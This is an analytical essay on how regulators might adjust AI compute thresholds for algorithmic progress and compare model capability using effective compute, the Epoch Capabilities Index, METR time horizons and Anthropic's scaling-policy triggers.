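Where damage is too speculative to estimate, a regulator could use the cost of defence, meaning what society would have to spend to offset the extra risk. For biology, this might include the cost of screening more orders for synthetic DNA. For cyberattacks, a regulator could also consult market prices, since software companies and brokers pay for undisclosed security flaws. But those prices reflect what a flaw is worth to its buyer, which may be much less than the damage it could do to everyone else.

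Using any of these weights means assuming that each extra point adds about the same amount of harm. That may be roughly true of finding software flaws, where a better model finds more of them. But if a model is useless to an attacker until it can help with the hardest step in making a weapon, nearly all of the harm comes from reaching that level of ability. A separate cutoff at that level would then work better than any weight.

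## Correcting compute for better algorithms

As methods improve, developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. A legal threshold of 10^26 operations therefore behaves like a sum of money written into a law and never adjusted for changes in prices. Inflation usually makes such sums stricter, so an inheritance tax that starts at $1 million reaches more modest estates every decade. A compute threshold gets laxer instead, as a sum of money does when prices fall. Suppose a 1975 law covered any computer costing over $1 million. If the price of constant quality fell by 20% a year, an equally powerful machine would have cost about $107,000 by 1985, and the law would not have covered it.

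### Effective compute

Researchers usually correct for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how much methods have improved since a reference date. If developers can now do with 10^25 operations what took 10^26 at the reference date, the factor is 10, and a training run of 10^25 operations counts as 10^26.

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a capability that took C operations at the reference date takes C/g^t after t years. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26/27, or 3.7 × 10^24, after three years, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25. If efficiency rises tenfold every year, it takes 10^23 after the same period.

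Some writers use the term more broadly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. It rounds the product, 11.25, down to 10. This is a reasonable measure of how fast developers' overall means are growing, but it would be the wrong correction for a threshold, because the operation count already reflects better chips and higher spending. A legislator who mistook the tenfold figure for the gain from algorithms would cut a threshold of 10^26 operations to 10^23 after three years, whereas the paper's figure of 3 for algorithms implies 3.7 × 10^24.

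### How researchers estimate the rate

Nobody can observe the efficiency factor directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Researchers work out how much capability should have risen from extra compute alone, and attribute the rest of the rise to better methods.

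The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law that other researchers had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction loss, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from real training runs.

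Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. If two models have the same size and amount of data, the equation predicts a lower loss for the newer one. As in the time-dummy regression for prices, the date accounts for whatever the other variables leave unexplained, but this equation assumes that progress is steady.

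Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff, and its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of N_eff and D_eff. For example, if parameter efficiency doubles every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of the equation to roughly 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, and judged each version by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. After three years, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^25 if the halving time were 22 months, and about 4 × 10^20 if it were 2 months. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the fastest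 rates.

Later writers have quoted very different intervals for this study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a doubling time of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly a 1.8- to 6.3-fold gain each year. Epoch AI's review of the field gives a 1.5- to 64-fold gain, calculated from updated data. A legislature could therefore use the study to justify a wide range of adjustments.

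### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers only pretraining and stops in 2023. Most newer estimates are higher, including those from MIRI's study of how quickly developers catch up with the leading models, a paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that Epoch AI's review covers, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which measures progress by combined benchmark scores instead of loss. The forum post *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives an informal guess. Epoch AI's review also gives one, and its author had worked on some of the studies it covers.

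| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year (range) | Compute after three years for what took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 (2 to 40) | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* | 4.5 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (2 to 50) | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI review, best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, best guess | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.3 × 10^22 |

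The ranges for the two best guesses are 80% intervals, and those for the other two are 95% intervals. The central estimates of the yearly rate differ by a factor of less than 7, but compounded over three years, the difference grows to a factor of about 300.

Several of these studies use what Epoch AI calls the "lines on a graph" approach. A researcher picks a level of capability, finds models that reached it with less and less compute, and measures how quickly the compute falls. Developers disclose little about their compute, so each line is fitted to only a handful of models and can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and was trained with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a 244-million-fold gain every year, but the difference arose because OpenAI and xAI used different methods.

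Statistical models like the one from 2024 have the opposite weakness, because they assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly bias the estimated growth rate, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI concludes that relaxing assumptions of this kind could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

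Three other problems affect both approaches. Public data on post-training is too scarce to show how fast its methods are improving. Developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. And researchers usually leave out the compute that went into a teacher model, which makes a distilled student look far more efficient than it was. Even so, Epoch AI thinks a several-fold gain in efficiency each year is likely, because different approaches give estimates in that range. In one fairly clean comparison it cites, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain each year.

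The rate at which algorithms improve may also change suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. These figures combine the effects of better methods and larger training runs. A forum user replied in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so the gains from two years of ordinary research probably appeared all at once. If so, a correction factor based on the years before 2026 would have been too low for OpenAI's newest models, and one based on 2026 may be too high for the next ones.

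Developers have much better data than outsiders do, but they have good reasons to keep it private. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A regulator that published its correction factor and the evidence for it would meet the same objection.

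### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They warned that some recent innovations might do little for small models, in which case nobody could use them to shrink a large training run by a factor of thousands.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods to test how much compute individual improvements save. They removed modern components one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

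They also compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger training run. Most of the other changes reduced compute by about the same factor at every scale they tested.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360 times from better algorithms since 2012. Measured in logarithms, 88% of it came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a correction published in 2022, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. For runs of only 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 20 times, less than chips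 improved over a decade.

This is good evidence that gains can depend on scale, but weaker evidence for the exact numbers. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore goes too far in treating the matter as settled. Ho and colleagues had also looked for changes in the scaling exponents and reported a negligible effect in an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models*. But their data came from published models that differed in many ways at once, so a controlled experiment is probably better at detecting such a change.

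### Why one correction factor is not enough

If gains depend on scale, no single factor can convert old compute into new. Let R(K, t) be the compute needed to reach capability K with the methods of date t. The correction factor between two dates is R(K, t₀) / R(K, t₁). It is the same for every level of capability only if R splits into two parts:

R(K, t) = r(K) × m(t)

Then r(K) cancels and leaves m(t₀) / m(t₁). A cost-of-living index needs the same condition, called homotheticity, to give the same answer for rich and poor households. In this analogy, capability corresponds to the standard of living and methods to prices. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, the condition means better methods shift the whole line sideways without making it steeper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes this in its main estimate, but acknowledges that the line could become steeper.

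Suppose that, above the minimum possible loss, the loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.04) with old methods and C^(−0.05) with new ones, and that the two perform equally at 10^15 operations. Matching an old run of C operations then takes less compute by a factor of:

(C / 10^15)^(1 − 0.04/0.05) = (C / 10^15)^0.2

The gain is 10 for an old run of 10^20 operations and about 158 for one of 10^26. A regulator who measured the gain in cheap experiments at 10^20 would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 10^25, but the threshold would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23 to keep covering the same capability.

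The choice of reference method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs. But the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers that closely resembles the choice between old and new weights in an index. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so efficiency rose 3.3-fold at the larger scale. With 10^25 operations, the 2026 methods would have matched a run of 2.5 × 10^25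 with the 2025 methods, so efficiency rose only 2.5-fold at the smaller scale. Over three years, the first rate compounds to a 37-fold gain and the second to a 16-fold gain.

Davidson suspects that AI companies measure their progress every few months. Compute grows little between such measurements, so the two methods should nearly agree. That agreement helps with his question of whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more compute. It doesn't give a regulator the right factor for a threshold, because that factor must be measured at the level of capability the threshold is meant to cover.

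The factor also depends on which ability the regulator cares about, especially when the improvement comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have been misleading when the training data varied. At 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.9 each year. This yearly factor is lower than any central estimate in the table, perhaps because the study covers only small models, pretraining and public methods.

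Developers choose data to improve the abilities they want to sell. If a company adds millions of programming exercises to its training data, it needs less compute to reach a given level of skill in coding, but not necessarily in biology. If it also removes virology papers as a safety measure, it may need more compute than before to reach a given level of skill in virology, even while its average efficiency rises. A correction based on general benchmarks would miss these differences between subjects.

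### Compute-equivalent gain

Some improvements add almost nothing to training compute but make a system much more capable. In 2023, Davidson and several colleagues proposed measuring these improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have had the same effect. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test, and 60 with a calculator. If the developer would have needed five times the training compute to reach 60 without the calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

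According to Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues usually found gains of 5 to 30 from individual improvements made after pretraining. The gain from the first reasoning models was later estimated at roughly 10 on science and mathematics tests. A regulator could multiply a model's training compute by such gains. For example, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and improved by a technique with a gain of 5 would count as 2 × 10^26, above the American threshold.

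The gains from several techniques don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues got 21.7 when they multiplied the gains they had measured separately, but applying all the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9. A developer required to multiply these gains would have overstated its effective compute by a factor of nearly three.

The measure also varies between tasks. A calculator helps a model greatly on an arithmetic test but not on a translation test. For some tasks, the measure has no finite value. A model that can search the web can report yesterday's news, which it couldn't do without search no matter how much compute was used to train it last year.

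### Who can reach a capability

A 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguishes two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher capability with the compute it already has. Developers with the most compute therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and others follow as the cost of reaching them falls.

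Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. A large company can afford that many, but a small company can afford only 10^24. The small company can reach the capability in two years if efficiency rises tenfold a year, or in just over four if it triples each year. By then, the large company can use 10^26 operations to produce a much more capable model. In this example, a threshold meant to identify the frontier could reasonably stay where it is, while one meant to cover the dangerous capability would have to fall by a factor of 100.

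*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found a similar division in data on real models. Progress at the frontier came mainly from compute, which had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while methods that all developers shared had improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. However, the study left out reasoning models. Kaplan later said that better algorithms had become the main source of growth in capability, so the study's finding about the frontier may already be out of date.

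The study also found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach a given capability. At that extreme, one company would need only 1.6 × 10^24 operations to reach a capability that took another company 10^26. A regulator that applied one correction factor to the whole industry would be too lenient with the more efficient company and too strict with the less efficient one.

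If efficiency keeps rising, lowering the threshold will eventually stop working. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers could then train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters of chips, and ultimately on a single consumer graphics card. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, performs roughly 10^22 operations in a year at 40% of its rated speed. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^22 in about eight years if efficiency tripled annually, in four years if it rose tenfold annually, and in just over two years if it rose 60-fold annually, the top of the range in *The Closing Window*.

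All of these periods assume that small training runs benefit as much as large ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small developers gain less from new methods, and capabilities will spread more slowly. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selected training text, by contrast, helps small models more, because they have little spare capacity, whereas large models can absorb text of lower quality. Since better data accounted for most of the gain they measured, small developers may be catching up faster than the experiments on model design suggest.

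### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic's rules once used effective compute to help decide when to test models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to the forum thread *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company would carry out a comprehensive assessment for such capabilities if six months had passed since the last one, or if effective compute had risen more than fourfold.

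Effective compute can rise fourfold through four times the compute, methods that are four times as efficient, or a doubling of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and passes the fourfold trigger in about six months, so the trigger and the six-month limit would have applied at almost the same time. If compute stayed flat while efficiency tripled each year, the fourfold rise would take 15 months, and the six-month limit would apply first.

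Anthropic's use of effective compute was much easier than correcting a legal threshold over many years. The company only had to compare a new model with the last one it had assessed, and it could use its own records of how its models improved with scale. Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress also matters less over a short period. Over six months, a threefold annual gain multiplies efficiency by 1.7 and a tenfold gain by 3.2, so choosing the wrong rate causes less than a twofold error, compared with a 37-fold error over three years. The main disadvantage was that outsiders couldn't check the calculation.

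Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, in which the company publishes its assessment of the dangers from its models. According to the online notes *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the previous report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how this changes its risk analysis. This wording raises the same difficulty as "more powerful than GPT-4", although Anthropic has already assessed the earlier models in detail.

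The new approach gives the public more to read, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the approach still relies largely on self-reporting. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of the company's board, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. An outside reviewer could at least question a decision that a new model was not significantly more capable.

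## Putting many test results on one scale

A company deciding whether its new model is "significantly more capable" than the last one may have hundreds of test results for each, with no agreed way of combining them. Examination boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers, because 60% on a hard paper may show more ability than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory, a statistical model for such cases, estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the same marks. Epoch AI has adapted it to AI in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Anthropic has an internal version called the AECI.

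### From test scores to an index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, assumes that all benchmark scores follow the same formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 145 and the slope is 0.2, a model at 140 should score σ(−1), or 27%, and a model at 150 should score σ(1), or 73%.

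The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08).

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce the models' actual scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare models despite these gaps, as long as enough of them have taken overlapping sets of tests.

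For example, suppose an old test has a difficulty of 130, and both it and a new test have a slope of 0.2. An old model is run only on the old test and scores 73%, which puts it at 135. An intermediate model is run on both. It scores 88% on the old test, which puts it at 140, and 12% on the new test, which must therefore have a difficulty of 150. A new model is run only on the new test and scores 73%, which puts it at 155. The new model is therefore 20 points above the old one, although they were never run on the same test. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so linking the tests requires several models that were run on both.

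This linking is the main attraction of the method, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes. Once a benchmark is saturated, the leading models all score near the top, so it no longer separates them. The method also reduces the effect of switching from one test to another. For example, two models might score 95% and 98% on an old test, and 5% and 20% on its harder replacement. If both tests have a slope of 0.2, the models are 4.7 points apart on the method's scale based on the old test, and 7.8 points apart based on the new one. The ratio of their raw scores changes far more, from about 1.03 to 4.

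The newest tests are the least reliably linked to the common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

The expected scores would all stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by 1,000, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the unit. The original study gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

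GPT-5 scores 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the current scale and 46% above it on the original scale, where they scored 2.65 and 1.81. Neither percentage is meaningful, so a law could refer to a model "10 ECI points above X" but not to one "20% more capable than X".

Even a threshold in points would need a frozen version of the index. Epoch AI estimates all scores jointly, so new results can slightly change the score of a model whose own results have not changed, and it may also revisit the two fixed points. A developer just below a threshold could cross it because another company released a model, as could also happen under win rates or GEKS.

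### Weights that nobody chose

The index has no list of weights, but the formula implies them. Epoch AI's current version estimates a noise level s for each benchmark, meaning how far scores typically stray from the formula. For scores that aren't close to 0% or 100%, a model's capability is roughly the value of C that makes this sum zero:

Σ (α/s²) × (actual score − expected score) = 0

Each benchmark's weight is therefore about α/s², where α is its slope and s is its noise. With equal noise, a point on ARC-AGI counts 2.6 times as much as a point on WeirdML, because its slope is 2.6 times as steep. Halving a benchmark's noise quadruples its weight.

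These weights can change which of two models ranks higher. For example, model X scores 40% in coding and 60% in biology, while model Y scores 80% in coding and 40% in biology. If both tests have a difficulty of 145, a slope of 0.2 and the same noise, X is rated 145 and Y is rated 147. If the slope is instead 0.3 for biology and 0.1 for coding, X is rated 145.8 and Y is rated 145.0.

A test gets a steep slope and low noise when its scores closely follow general capability. A virology test will therefore count heavily if stronger general-purpose models do better on it, but will count for little if only a few specialised models pass it, however dangerous the skill is. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field. This weighting is reasonable for tracking general progress, but it gives the least weight to abilities that general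 scores don't predict, which are the ones a regulator most needs to test separately.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. The paper's own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online notes *Epoch AI*. AECI scores depend on what Anthropic has chosen to test, and they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

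### How much one number leaves out

Researchers can use principal component analysis to check whether one number is enough to summarize the test results. It finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If two tests are put on the same scale and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the first combination accounts for 90% of their combined variance.

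*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarises two such studies, both of models that are now old. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a few components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed essentially the same data that the index uses and found that two components explained most of the variation. One was close to the ECI. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

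The errors of the one-number formula show the same pattern. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

These results overstate how well a single number would compare models of similar capability, because the data include both very weak and very strong models. Suppose general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and an unrelated specialism has a standard deviation of 3. General capability then accounts for 92% of their combined variance. Among frontier models, where the standard deviation of general capability might be 2 and that of the specialism still 3, general capability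 accounts for 31%. A one-number index is therefore good at separating models several years apart, but both it and dominance are much worse at separating the current leaders.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for some fields, including mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general one leaves out, so it is a better starting point for a rule about cyberattacks.

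### Measuring capability in human working time

METR's time horizon has a unit that means something outside the tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which a model should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR uses more than a hundred software tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model attempts each task about eight times, and that METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

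chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI formula with human working time in place of estimated difficulty.

The choice of success rate can change the ranking. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6, and another has a 50% horizon of three hours and a β of 1. At 80% success, the first model's horizon is 48 minutes and the second's is 69. A company that wants dependable work would prefer the second model, but an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once might prefer the first.

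Time horizons are also hard to measure for the strongest models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the task set was nearly saturated. It contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had estimated the human working time rather than measured it. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the estimates couldn't establish which model was more capable.

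Choices about the analysis also add uncertainty. About 15% of the tasks are public, and METR (2026) found that leaving them out lowered the estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40% but hardly changed those of most other models. Errors in the human working times probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models. One correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

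When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, but it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A law that used one of the models it left out as a reference would have had no horizon for that model on the new tasks.

### Tasks without an answer key

Both the ECI and the original time horizon rely mainly on tasks whose results a program can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so developers can improve models most easily on them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on the ECI, on METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics tests, apparently because of reasoning models. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside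 tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for that setting, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare against.

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Ten days later, METR published results that support this claim. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks can't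 show how wide the gap is, but they test abilities that a coding benchmark could easily miss.

The gap between test scores and actual performance may be larger in everyday work. Several writers convert ECI scores into time horizons and extend the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this difference may come from the conversion, which goes well beyond the range METR could measure accurately. The rest is probably because everyday work is messier than benchmark tasks. Either way, a regulator shouldn't read a converted score as the length of job that a model can do unsupervised.

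### Measuring an acceleration

Some thresholds depend on how fast capability is growing rather than on its level. Anthropic's policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI could plausibly be the cause.

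METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate that excluded the newest internal models was lower, at about 1.7. METR concluded more broadly that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.

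That interval includes both a modest acceleration and one well above Anthropic's threshold. Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, but based this on what it expected from future models. The company could do so without determining whether progress had already accelerated that much, because its policy uses the word "expect".

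The same scores also fit other explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fitted quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Commenting on METR's report in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI's progress on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If so, Anthropic's acceleration might be a delayed effect of the same change in training rather than a result of AI doing research. METR acknowledged that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

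Short records of progress can also produce false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulated data to test its method of detecting a doubling in the speed of progress. The method usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also falsely detected a doubling in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration. METR's analysis was different and also used private evidence, so this false-alarm rate doesn't apply to it directly.

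### Whether equal steps are equal gains

A claim that progress has doubled in speed assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Statisticians call a scale with this property, such as degrees Celsius, an interval scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, because each measures something related to capability but not identical to it.

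Suppose that successive models, released six months apart, score 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160. Progress appears to double in speed after the third model. But if we halve all the distances above 120, the models stay in the same order, their scores become 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and progress appears steady.

Epoch AI has reason to prefer one particular scale because equal steps on it multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. On a test with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a gain of ten points always multiplies the odds by 7.4. A model that starts at 140 improves from 27% to 73%, and one that starts at 160 improves from 95% to 99.3%. The first gain adds far more right answers, but the second cuts errors by a factor of seven. The two gains count as equal on this scale because of the shape of the logistic curve, not because of evidence that they are equally useful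 or dangerous.

Measuring in human working time doesn't remove the difficulty. When Epoch AI launched the index, five ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so ten points would take a model from 1 hour to 4, or from 16 hours to 64. Both are fourfold increases, but the first adds 3 hours and the second adds 48. Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on whether someone counts the ratio or the hours added.

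Lewis's objection is strong against claims about the size of a gain but much weaker against claims about how models rank. A model that does better on a broad set of tests is probably better at the underlying abilities, whatever the units. The acceleration in 2024 is also more credible because it appeared on three different measures, although two of them use a logistic curve and Epoch AI put the third on a logarithmic scale. A legislature can therefore defend a threshold based on whether a model is above a given score more easily than one based on whether progress has doubled.

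### What "more capable than X" would mean

| Measure | What it means to be more capable than X | Where it often cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Higher expected scores on mostly checkable tests, weighted by how well each test separates models | Rivals within about five points |
| AECI | The same, on tests that are mostly internal to Anthropic | Most comparisons with other companies' models |
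| Index for one field | Higher expected scores on tests in that field | Models with few results in the field |
| 50% time horizon | An even chance of success on software tasks that take people longer | Models near or beyond the longest tasks |

The five-point figure comes from the uncertainty in typical scores. In a table that predates its current method, Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0 (interval 149.0 to 157.0). If these are 90% intervals and the errors are independent and roughly normal, there is a 73% chance that Gemini 3 Pro is more capable on this measure. The gap would have to be about 5.3 points for 95% confidence. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have advanced the frontier by 14 points a year, so a gap of that size is four or five months of progress.

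Larger differences are easy to settle. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so even a ten-point error would leave no doubt about which is ahead.
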